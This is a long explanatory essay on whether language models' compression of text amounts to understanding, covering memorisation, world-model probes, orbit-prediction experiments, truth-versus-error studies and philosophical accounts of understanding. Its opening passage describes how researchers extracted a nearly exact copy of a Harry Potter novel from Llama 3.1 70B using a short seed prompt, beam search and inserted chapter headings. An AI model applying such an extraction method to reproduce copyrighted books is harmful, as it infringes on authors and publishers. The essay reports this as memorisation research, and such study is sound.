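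Prompting a model with 50 tokens of a book at a time requires already having the book. The researchers therefore started Llama 3.1 70B with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first words of the Harry Potter novel. The program kept track of the eight most probable continuations at once, which made the output the same on every run. The model continued from its own earlier output, but it tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the researchers inserted the next chapter heading there. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers stress that this book is an extreme case.

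Cooper and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed threshold of 0.1% with one measured on unseen text. They paired each of four books with a newer book by the same author and set the threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book. They first removed quotations from older works, because one of the newer novels repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. The share of text above the threshold was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none for the thriller *Killer Instinct*.

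The model can recite much less of *The Da Vinci Code* than the two thirds these percentages might suggest. A passage with a probability of 10^−21 has a code length of 70 bits, so the weights hold some information about it, but reproducing it takes another 70 bits. Sampling would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. In 100,000 attempts, the model would produce only 12.3% of the novel exactly, or at least 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. A model may therefore have partly stored far more text than it can reproduce.

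Commercial chatbots have also produced long, nearly word-for-word stretches of books, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports.

### Which passages a model stores

How often a passage is repeated in the training text seems to matter most for whether a model stores it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues still recovered four short stretches of Coates's book from it. These were famous quotations in the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably learned them from other sources. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all stored the same two stretches of *Beloved*, which contain its most-quoted lines.

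Storing repeated passages word for word can improve compression. Suppose that general patterns of English let a model encode a 50-token passage in 145 bits, and that the passage occurs k times in the training text. Without storing it, the model needs 145k bits. If the passage is in the weights, the model needs only a few bits each time, say 10, to recognise that the passage is starting. An ideal code would use 145 bits to store the passage, so storing it would shorten the total description from the second copy. A real network is less efficient. If each 16-bit weight holds 3.6 bits of text, storing the passage adds about 640 bits to the size of the model, and the total is shorter only from the fifth copy. Even a perfect application of the minimum description length principle would therefore leave some text stored word for word in the model.

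By the same calculation, distinctive passages are better candidates for memorisation than bland ones. A sentence of stock phrases might take only 20 bits to encode without being memorised, so recognising it and encoding it in 10 bits saves only 10.

In practice a developer fixes the number of weights before training, so storing one thing leaves less room for others. Using a bit to store a passage with 100 copies saves about 100 bits, while using it to store a rule of grammar may save billions. The best use of the space is therefore to learn the most common patterns first, then much-repeated passages and well-known facts, then rarer ones until the space runs out.

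Pan and colleagues derive the same order, from common syntax to rare facts, using a mathematical account of how text arises. One part of the account supplies sentence structure and another supplies facts. They assume that the frequencies of facts follow Zipf's law, under which the thousandth most common item appears about a thousandth as often as the most common. Each additional fact a model learns is rarer than the last and so saves fewer bits, which would explain why larger models improve by smaller and smaller amounts. The theory also explains some invented answers, since a model may have learned the usual form of a sentence about an obscure person without having stored the fact that belongs in it.

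Actual models don't follow this order exactly. Among models with about 70 billion weights, DeepSeek's stored only 4% of *The Alchemist* and Alibaba's only 6%, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 70B. Newer Llama models typically stored more of particular books than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to training choices, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates, but nobody fully understands why a model stores one passage and not another.

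### Why rare cases may have to stay

Storing something that occurs only once in the training text doesn't shorten the description of that text. But Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a program often has to store such cases to do well on new data. He was writing about classification, where a program learns to assign labels to examples. By his definition, a program memorises an example's label if it gets the label right after training on that example but would probably get it wrong without it.

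Suppose 1,000 photographs in a labelled collection of 100,000 animal photographs each show a different rare breed. No other photograph helps with these breeds, so a program can learn each one only by storing the label of a single picture. If each breed makes up about one in 100,000 future photographs, a program that ignores them all will get about 1% of new pictures wrong, which is a lot for a program that otherwise gets only 0.5% wrong. Feldman argues that real collections have many such cases, a "long tail" of kinds that are individually rare but common in total.

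Memorizing rare examples is compatible with compression. If a fixed collection has only one picture of a breed, storing that picture doesn't help compress the collection, but it can help with new data if the breed appears again. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that stored rare cases can also help a network handle new combinations of features.

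Feldman's result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because it is about labels, not passages. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* questions how far the theory applies even to typical collections of labelled data. The closest equivalent to a label in text is probably a fact, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, which a model can store without the sentence that stated it. Facts take much less space than wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks, about 20.5 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. Storing the words themselves would take roughly 80 billion bits. So the need to remember rare facts explains why models keep many specific details, but not why one would store a whole novel word for word.

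Storing accidental details can also make a model generalise worse. Badger and Neligeorge prove that, in a certain sense, this happens when training pushes a model's loss below the entropy of its training text, because the model can then improve only by learning accidents of that text. In their experiments, small language models predicted new text better when training stopped pushing each token's loss below its estimated entropy. But a rare fact and a typing error may each occur only once, and nothing in the training text marks which will be useful later. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), the usual measure of memorisation does not distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones, so a model that keeps the useful ones will also keep some useless ones.

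## Does compressing text capture the world it describes or only the text?

Large language models predict most of their training text from regularities. According to step 3 of the argument, these include regularities of the world the text describes. But writing also has regularities of its own, such as spelling, grammar and stock phrases, and a program can save many bits by using only those.

Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler with a stenographer to distinguish capturing the world a text describes from capturing only the text. Suppose Tycho Brahe had recorded the position of Mars on 1,000 consecutive nights, in lines such as "On the 12th of March Mars stood at 143 degrees 27 minutes". That line's 57 characters take 456 bits in ordinary storage. A stenographer can drop the words and dates and write only the position. A circle has 21,600 minutes of arc, so each position takes 14.4 bits. Kepler's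 laws shorten the record further, because they can be used to calculate the positions from the orbits of Mars and the Earth. Only the errors of observation remain to be recorded, which might take 3 bits a night. Stating the laws and the orbits might take another 1,000 bits, or 1 bit a night.

The stenographer's shorthand removes 97% of the original record, and Kepler's laws remove only about another 2%, but only the laws predict where Mars will be the next night. Queloz and Beckmann note that the shorthand would work on other records in the same notation but would not help anyone find Venus. They call compression "promiscuous" because the same data can be compressed through very different structures. To find out which structure a network has learned, researchers have examined its internals or given it new tasks that a model of the subject would make easier.

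### Board positions recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves. Each token stood for the square where a player had just put a disc. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves.

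To know which moves are legal, a person has to work out which discs are where. To test whether the network did something similar, the researchers trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to read the board from the network's internal values. The probe recovered the board with high accuracy, but only when it could combine the values in complicated ways. A linear probe, which can only multiply the values by fixed numbers and add them up, did badly. The more complicated probe may therefore have worked out part of the board itself.

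Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they tested for black and white discs, while the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe can read this encoding. Because the rules are the same for both colours, the encoding also lets the network use one set of rules for both players. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe works even on a network with a single layer.

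Probes show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the internal values mid-game to represent a different board, for example one with a disc on a square that had been empty. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner take this to show that the board representation helps cause the predictions.

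This is good evidence for step 3 in a very small world. Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves fully determines the board, and there are few simpler ways to predict legal moves than tracking the board. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and there are many simpler ways to predict the next word than tracking that situation.

### Places and facts in language models

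In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an internal pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of it. The pattern became active for many descriptions of the bridge, including "the coloured bridge in SF", in several languages and in pictures. It became strongly active only for that bridge, though other bridges could activate it weakly. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic, even answering "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

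All these descriptions refer to the bridge but don't share any particular words, so a single pattern for them suggests that the model has captured something beyond the text. But the model was also trained on pictures, so this isn't a result about text alone. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers still dispute the reliability of the method for finding such patterns, since it can pick up statistical artefacts.

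A single concept is also a long way from a model of how things are related. The 2025 Anthropic study that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers included a test of two linked facts. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found that the model represented Texas as a step between the question and the answer. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorized the sentence with its ending, the replacement would not be expected to change the answer to Sacramento.

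Other researchers have used probes to find values in Llama 2 models that track latitude, longitude and historical periods. Few sentences state a town's latitude, so the models probably inferred much of this from what writers say about places, as Sutskever's colour example would suggest.

But language models also have internal structures that concern only the text. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, cites a mechanism in GPT-2 Small that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, so that after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it favours "Mary". The mechanism consists of 26 components in seven groups, and it would work just as well for invented people. Queloz and Beckmann note that such structure can be deep, since a grammar is a much greater discovery than a table of word sequences. One model can evidently hold structure about the world and structure about the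 text, so a result about how it represents the geography of Texas is weak evidence about how it represents the motives of suspects in a detective story.

### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

The main evidence against step 3 comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and encoded the planets' positions as 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on these tokens. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

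Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, which explains the orbits by a force that depends on the masses and the distance. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted them well from the same 1%.

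They repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For five different samples, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. Three don't contain the distance, including one that makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. For the method that received the true values, the program found Newton's law every time.

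Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that differ from one sample to the next. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search for the formula that best fits the network's answers will return something arbitrary whenever those answers are bad. The formulas show that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but not that it applied five other laws.

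A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so one might also object that positions can't reveal it. The researchers allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from every orbit in the larger test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

### Kepler's laws were enough

A more serious objection is that the training data didn't favor learning Newton's law over Kepler's description of the orbits. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet moved in a perfect ellipse. Once the star's mass is known, four numbers determine such an orbit in a plane. They can be the ellipse's size, elongation and direction and the planet's starting point on it, as in Kepler's description, or two numbers each for the planet's starting position and velocity, as in Newton's. The two descriptions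 are about equally short, so better compression wouldn't favor the one with forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the network had failed and blamed the tokens first. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated, and even after 20 billion tokens it had only a rough map of space. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that points on a circular orbit had turned into four blurred clouds. Without a good map, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

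They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as plain numbers. With these networks, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random errors to the positions during training taught the networks to correct for such errors, and they then predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens.

The networks still didn't find Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force on the planet and the shape of its ellipse, and varied how many earlier positions the network could use. The table shows how well the probes could read each quantity, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

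| Quantity | 100 earlier positions | 2 earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it had many positions available, but computed forces, as Newton did, when it had only two. Two positions are enough to determine the planet's position and velocity, and the researchers chose that number because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more.

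The networks with more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve through many points averages out their errors. So in this experiment, lower prediction error was associated with Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would cope with situations unlike any in its training data. Their evidence comes only from probes, so it is weaker than the evidence from Othello, where researchers also changed the internal values and saw the predictions change accordingly.

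Queloz and Beckmann point out that Kepler's laws describe planets well, but moons, comets, tides and falling objects would each need further rules, while Newton's laws cover them all. The more kinds of data a compressor has to handle, the more it gains from the deeper description. A language model is trained on text about all of these subjects, so it is better placed to find that description than a network trained only on orbits. Training may still not find the shorter description, as GPT-3's trouble with long sums showed.

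### Othello again

Vafa and colleagues also returned to Othello with a test that didn't use probes. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on 100 examples, and looked at how it labelled other games. Two orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that organises games by their boards should give both the same label.

The transformer had trained on 20 million games. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to use the board on a new task.

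The networks seem to have kept what they needed to choose a legal move and little more. They tended to treat different boards as alike when those boards allowed exactly the same moves. A network trained to reconstruct the whole board often made mistakes, but the board it produced frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which changing the board representation changed the predicted moves, because a network can use a representation to predict moves even if the representation leaves out other details of the board.

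Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler game, in which a piece moves left or right along a line of five squares. Every network always predicted a legal move, but the networks differed in how well they treated identical positions alike. The transformer scored 0.48 on this measure, while the LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.78. In Othello, networks with better scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more discs.

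### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce almost the same output in different ways. Each network draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) points out that, because the pixels are the only possible inputs, researchers can draw what every unit does across the whole picture, which nobody can do for a language model and all its possible texts.

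Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of variations. One of these networks draws a butterfly. The researchers trained another network by the usual method until it drew a nearly identical butterfly.

In the Picbreeder network, many units correspond to recognisable features of the picture, and changing a weight alters the butterfly in an orderly way. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation unified and factored. They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled, because its units form an irregular patchwork that does not follow the butterfly's symmetry, and changing a weight distorts the picture incoherently. The same difference appeared when they changed many weights at once in random directions, and it remained large when they looked for order in combinations of units. They also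 found a lack of order in a trained network that used a different type of unit to draw an apple.

The butterfly is symmetric, so a compressor should store one wing and an instruction to mirror it, which takes fewer bits than storing both wings. The trained network's error was low even though its internal structure didn't reflect the symmetry. Training reduced the error in the picture but didn't penalize complex weights, as the minimum description length principle would. In the modular addition experiment, a penalty on large weights pushed the network from memorizing answers towards using a rule.

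However, each of these networks learned only one picture. A network that had to draw thousands of butterflies would save much more by encoding symmetry once, and a language model can reuse what it learns across trillions of tokens. The comparison shows that a network can produce nearly perfect output without being orderly inside, but not how disordered a language model is. Internal order may matter later, because *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that the orderly networks are less prone to losing old abilities when they learn new ones.

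### Does compression favour the truth?

Writers are often wrong, and a model of their text has to predict their mistakes too. Compression may still favour true statements. A sum has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the right answers follow a pattern while the mistakes look like noise. Hinton's network learned from wrongly labelled digits in this way.

In the single-author preprint *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the idea on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the mistakes were random. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

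Comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a single wrong one would be misleading. If a mistake can take ten forms, a network that only copies the frequencies in its training text gives the right answer 50% and each wrong one 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any particular wrong one, although right and wrong answers are equally likely overall. Krestnikov therefore divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the right answer and every wrong answer the error generator could produce, about 12 per problem on average for random mistakes. A network that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure however many forms a mistake can take.

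| Weights in the network | Comparisons with one random mistake that the right answer wins | Right answer's share against all random mistakes | Right answer's share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest network favoured the right answer over random mistakes by 9 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the one-to-one comparisons suggest. Small networks give a lot of probability to answers that never occurred, so their low shares for the right answer don't show a preference for mistakes. When Krestnikov trained networks on similar problems with no wrong solutions, the right answer's share was 99.7% in the largest network but 64.1% in the smallest.

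Against a consistent false rule, the right answer had no advantage at any size. Its share was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. For solutions of equal length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%. Networks of a newer design with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights gave similar results on unseen problems. The right answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random mistakes and 49.3% to 50.7% against a false rule.

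Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, taking 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and replacing names consistently, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Networks trained on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true one in only 45.9% to 48.7% of new pairs.

### Why consistent falsehoods compress as well

The difference comes from how many bits it takes to encode the wrong answers. If each mistake takes one of 12 equally likely forms, specifying it takes about 3.6 bits, or about 18,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A false rule takes perhaps a hundred bits to state and then produces all 5,000 wrong answers. The rule a(b + c) = ab + c, for example, is no longer than the correct one, so a compressor that has to encode both sets of solutions gains nothing by favoring the correct rule.

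Krestnikov remarks that "models compress text, not reality", and an ideal predictor wouldn't favour the truth over random mistakes. Half of the solutions in the training text are right, so a predictor that can't tell which kind is coming should give the right answer a probability of 50%. Giving it 59% takes about 0.02 more bits per answer. The largest network's modest preference for the right answer therefore makes its compression of that text worse than the best possible, and minimizing the loss would remove that preference.

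An earlier version of the preprint made the stronger claim that networks reject a false system more firmly the longer its description is, but Krestnikov has withdrawn it. The evidence had come largely from one-to-one comparisons. When two false rules replaced one, the right answer won 79% of these comparisons, up from 47%, but its share of the total probability stayed at about 48%. In another test, lengthening the false rule from 1 stored number to 64 did not raise the right answer's share in the largest network, which went from 55.6% to 51.3%.

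The 55.6% is an exception to the main result because it shows a preference for the right answer over a single false rule. Krestnikov has no explanation for it. The rule changed only the first multiplication in each solution, so a network had to learn when to apply it. This may have made the rule harder to learn, but the experiment doesn't settle the question.

How well a network can predict the mistakes seems to matter more than the length of their description. In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the same possible wrong answers and changed only the rule for choosing among them in the training text. When the rule depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, networks could learn it, and the right answer's share fell to 43–45%. When it depended on the sum of all the numbers, they couldn't, and the share stayed at 53–56%. Even with the learnable rule, the right answer beat the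 particular wrong answer in the training text. The low share may also mean that the networks had become less sure of the arithmetic in general.

Krestnikov studied small networks and artificial texts, and makes no claims about commercial models. But the problem is familiar, since random slips by different writers tend to cancel out, while a popular misconception has the same form wherever it appears.

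### What would break the tie

A majority of careful writers would help a model favour the truth, but only because they are a majority. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's experiments followed the false rule, the networks preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. When the mistakes were random, the correct answer did better than its frequency would suggest. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, the correct answer's share was 36.1%, compared with the 20% that copying the training frequencies would give.

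Text that connects a claim to other subjects can also help. The false rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15. If x is 1, the original expression equals 21, but the false result equals 11. A false solution that includes this check needs an extra rule to explain the mismatch, or a second false rule to hide it. When Krestnikov added a chain of checks to the problems, the right answer did better in one-to-one comparisons, but he didn't measure its share of the total probability. Checks like this also influence what people write, because someone who notices the mismatch will usually correct the solution. False beliefs are most likely to survive in large numbers when people rarely have occasion to check them.

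The altered Wikipedia paragraphs show how well a falsehood can pass such checks. If someone swapped the names of France and Japan throughout all writing, along with every other name that depends on them, the sentences would fit together as well as before. No amount of compression could reveal the swap, because the two versions would have the same structure, but a traveller or a photograph of a road sign could.

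Even when writers have checked a claim, a language model may not benefit from that checking. Kelly argues that compression preserves patterns that recur across the training text but loses the link between a particular statement and the evidence for it. A model can learn what a citation looks like without keeping the link that made the original trustworthy. Kelly's argument is philosophical. A model that can look up documents or run calculations could restore some of those links with evidence from outside its weights.

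## Is good compression sufficient for understanding, and is it necessary?

The last step of the argument is that a language model understands the world if it has compressed its training text by capturing regularities of the world as well as of the writing. Some theorists think this is true by definition, because they take understanding to be compression of the right kind. Others think that understanding makes compression possible, so good compression is at most evidence of understanding.

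### Definitions

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, takes the simplest view: "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" (*Epistemology as Information Theory*, 2006). In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the observations, and comprehending them as explaining many facts from few assumptions. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that a sufficiently complicated rule can fit any world. So if a thousand bits of observations need a thousand-bit theory, they have no real theory. Chaitin accepts that this puts some things beyond comprehension, including mathematical facts that do not follow from any theory simpler than they are.

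*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) defines one person as understanding something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. She needs both a representation to keep in mind and a process for unpacking it. The context determines which information is useful. For example, knowing the fonts in a logic textbook isn't useful to someone trying to pass as a logician.

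Wilkenfeld's examples come from teaching logic. A student who has crammed for an exam may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he couldn't. Wilkenfeld instead knows some basic facts and rules, and rebuilds the derivation when he needs it. A fellow graduate student of his once memorised a whole proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step in the middle. Much like Block's table machine, that student had stored lines but nothing to rebuild them from. *Compressing Graphs*, a later paper in *Erkenntnis*, combines this account with the older idea that understanding means grasping how things connect. It treats what a person understands as a graph, a network of linked items, that can be compressed.

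Zenil (2019) argues in *Compression is Comprehension* that a good model must explain more with less and also give its result before the event happens. A program that took two years to predict where a planet will be in two years would be useless.

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim, Zenil and colleagues have since built an intelligence test on these ideas, *SuperARC* (2026). AI systems are given sequences of digits and must predict the next ones, or write a formula or program that reproduces the sequence. To estimate how complex a short sequence is, the researchers run a very large number of small programs and look at their outputs.

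They found that the formulas language models wrote grew longer as the sequences became more complex, until some answers merely repeated the sequence, and they interpreted this as a failure to find concise models. But a perfect compressor's formulas would also grow, because a more complex sequence is by definition one whose shortest program is longer. Repeating the sequence is evidence against a system only when the sequence has a known short rule. In a separate task, three models built for numerical series predicted the last digit of regular binary sequences. One got 70% right, and the others barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. The chatbots in the study included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which are now several generations old.

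Queloz and Beckmann deny that compression and understanding are the same thing. On their definition, a cognitive system understands a domain if it has a mental model that reflects the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress data from that domain. Shorter, more accurate and more widely applicable models give deeper understanding. Whatever a model can predict needn't be stored separately, so they regard compression as a by-product, the "representational shadow" of understanding.

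They also ask why people have the concept of understanding. Nobody can watch a pilot or a doctor in every situation, so people look for understanding as a quick sign that someone will stay competent in unfamiliar cases. They argue that this need pushes human understanding towards a few clear principles, because experts, unlike systems trained only to predict, have to convince others of their competence and pass it on to students.

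### Compressors that know nothing about the subject

A ZIP program can shrink a legal contract without understanding the law. Taken alone, Chaitin's slogan implies that the program has understood the contract a little by encoding it in fewer bits. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the other accounts avoid it in different ways.

Wilkenfeld answers that he is defining understanding for people. A computer could shorten a proof by spotting repeated strings of symbols, but hardly anyone could store a proof that way, and the kinds of compression that people do find useful generally help them understand. He allows that memorising patterns of colour, a terrible way for most people to understand a painting, might suit an artist who wants to know why the picture provokes such strong reactions. This answers the objection about the ZIP program, but it leaves unclear whether any machine could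 understand on his account.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues distinguish between statistical compression, which exploits repeated strings and unequal frequencies, and finding the program behind the data. gzip does only the first. The digits of pi show the difference, since a short program can generate them even though they look statistically random. But finding the program isn't sufficient for understanding either. A system could discover the formula behind a list of numbers and still be unable to tell whether they were temperatures or share prices.

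Queloz and Beckmann answer that a ZIP program does grasp shallow patterns in strings, and that what matters is which structure a compressor has captured. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that compression is sufficient for understanding the subject matter. Their definition also awkwardly implies that a ZIP program has a very shallow understanding of character strings, unless the program doesn't count as a cognitive system. The definition doesn't settle which programs count.

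A description can also be short because it fits accidents of the data. Wilkenfeld considers 22 points scattered around a simple curve. A complicated formula that passes through them all could be shorter than the simple curve plus a list of 22 errors. He concedes that, for someone who wants to understand those 22 points and nothing else, the complicated formula gives more understanding. The simple curve is better for someone who cares how the points fit into the rest of the world. Queloz and Beckmann avoid the concession by measuring future data. On their account, the ideal model M has the lowest value of

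L(future data given M) + λ L(M)

where L is a length in bits and λ sets how much a short model matters. A physicist in search of a unifying law might set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the particulars of one culture might set it low. Since nobody has the future data yet, people have to use past data instead, and they risk fitting its accidents.

### Logic with a single connective

In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys used a system of logic to argue against the idea that more unified theories give more understanding. Ordinary logic has several connectives: "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that one is enough. It is written A ↑ B and means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Four years later, Jean Nicod reduced the axioms to a single formula with twelve letters. With one connective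 and one axiom, the system is about as economical as it can get, but most people find it far harder to reason with.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that the objection counts only the length of the model. It leaves out the length of the data encoded with the model, which here is ordinary reasoning, and that gets longer. They write "A if and only if B" with twelve letters. A shorter version, (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)), has six, but it still uses each letter three times. Nesting one such statement inside another therefore takes 21 letters, and a third level takes 66, while ordinary notation needs three and four.

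This reply works only if the longer expressions have to be written out. Someone using the single connective could define "or" and the other familiar connectives once, in perhaps a hundred symbols, and then write as briefly as before. Proofs from Nicod's axiom are also long, but a program could find them by mechanical search instead of storing them. So if the data are only the truths of logic, the total description stays short. The disadvantage of the one-axiom system is mostly the work of unpacking it, which a count of bits doesn't include.

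Wilkenfeld replies that most people simply memorise the single-connective system, so they haven't compressed anything. He adds a better-matched comparison, the logician Gottlob Frege's system, which used only the familiar connectives "not" and "if … then". The later method of natural deduction has more rules but follows ordinary reasoning more closely, and it still seems an advance in understanding.

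However, anyone who wants to understand logic itself, rather than use it to reason about other things, learns something important from the fact that one connective is enough. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the value of a compression depends on the subject and the task.

### Short descriptions that take too long to unpack

In the 1980s the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure of the work needed to decompress a string. Roughly, a string's depth is the time that a program close to the shortest possible length takes to print it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program prints it almost at once. A record of coin tosses is also shallow because its shortest program contains the record itself. A deep string has a short program, but every program that short takes a very long time to print it.

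A program of a few thousand bytes could list the best move in every chess position by working through every possible continuation. Somebody who has just learned the rules therefore has a very short and perfectly accurate description of best play. But there are around 10^44 legal positions by common estimates, so at a billion positions a second the program would need over 10^17 times the age of the universe. A grandmaster's knowledge takes up far more space and includes mistakes, but it produces a good move within seconds.

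Chaitin thinks the size of ideas matters more than the time they take to work out, and says he doesn't care how long the smallest program runs. By that standard, the beginner comprehends perfect chess. The beginner fails both Zenil's condition about time and Wilkenfeld's requirement that a person can actually generate the information. Queloz and Beckmann require a person's model to be manageable in thought as well as small enough to store. But their formula has no term for time, so on the formula alone the exhaustive search would rank above the grandmaster.

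A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't lower its loss with a rule that takes years to apply. In this respect, its compression is better evidence of usable knowledge than a short program, which could take that long to run. Because of the same limit, training doesn't reward a model for learning regularities that take too long to work out between one token and the next.

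### Explanations, what-if questions and contact with things

People expect someone who understands a subject to be able to explain it, to say what would happen if something were different, and perhaps to have had some contact with it. The accounts differ in how far they include these expectations.

| Account | Limit on unpacking time | Explanation | What-if questions | Contact with the things described |
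|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaitin | none | the short program is the explanation | not required | not required |
| Wilkenfeld | a person must be able to do the unpacking | usual, not required | if the context makes them relevant | accuracy only |
| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | none, though Zenil had set one | systems must write a formula or program | not tested; systems predict the next digits | not required |
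| Queloz and Beckmann | for people, through the limits of thought | a sign of understanding | a sign of understanding | only through the data to be predicted |

Queloz and Beckmann list five signs of understanding: accurate predictions, success on hard new problems, good answers to what-if questions, mistakes that follow a pattern rather than appearing at random, and the ability to explain, which they describe as passing a model on to someone else.

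What-if questions show most clearly why good compression isn't sufficient for understanding. Suppose a barometer's needle falls on 20% of days, and a storm follows on 80% of those days and 5% of the others. One person thinks that falling needles cause storms, and another thinks that low air pressure causes both. Both can give every combination of needle and weather the same probability. For example, both can give a falling needle followed by a storm a probability of 16%, so they need the same 2.6 bits to record such a day. They disagree only about whether pushing the needle down by hand would make a storm more likely, and a record of needle readings and weather can't show who is right.

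Text about broken and tampered-with barometers can help a language model learn that changing a barometer's reading doesn't change the weather, because knowing this helps it predict those passages. This depends on writers having done the experiment or thought it through. For questions that nobody has tested or thought through, two models with the same loss could give opposite answers.

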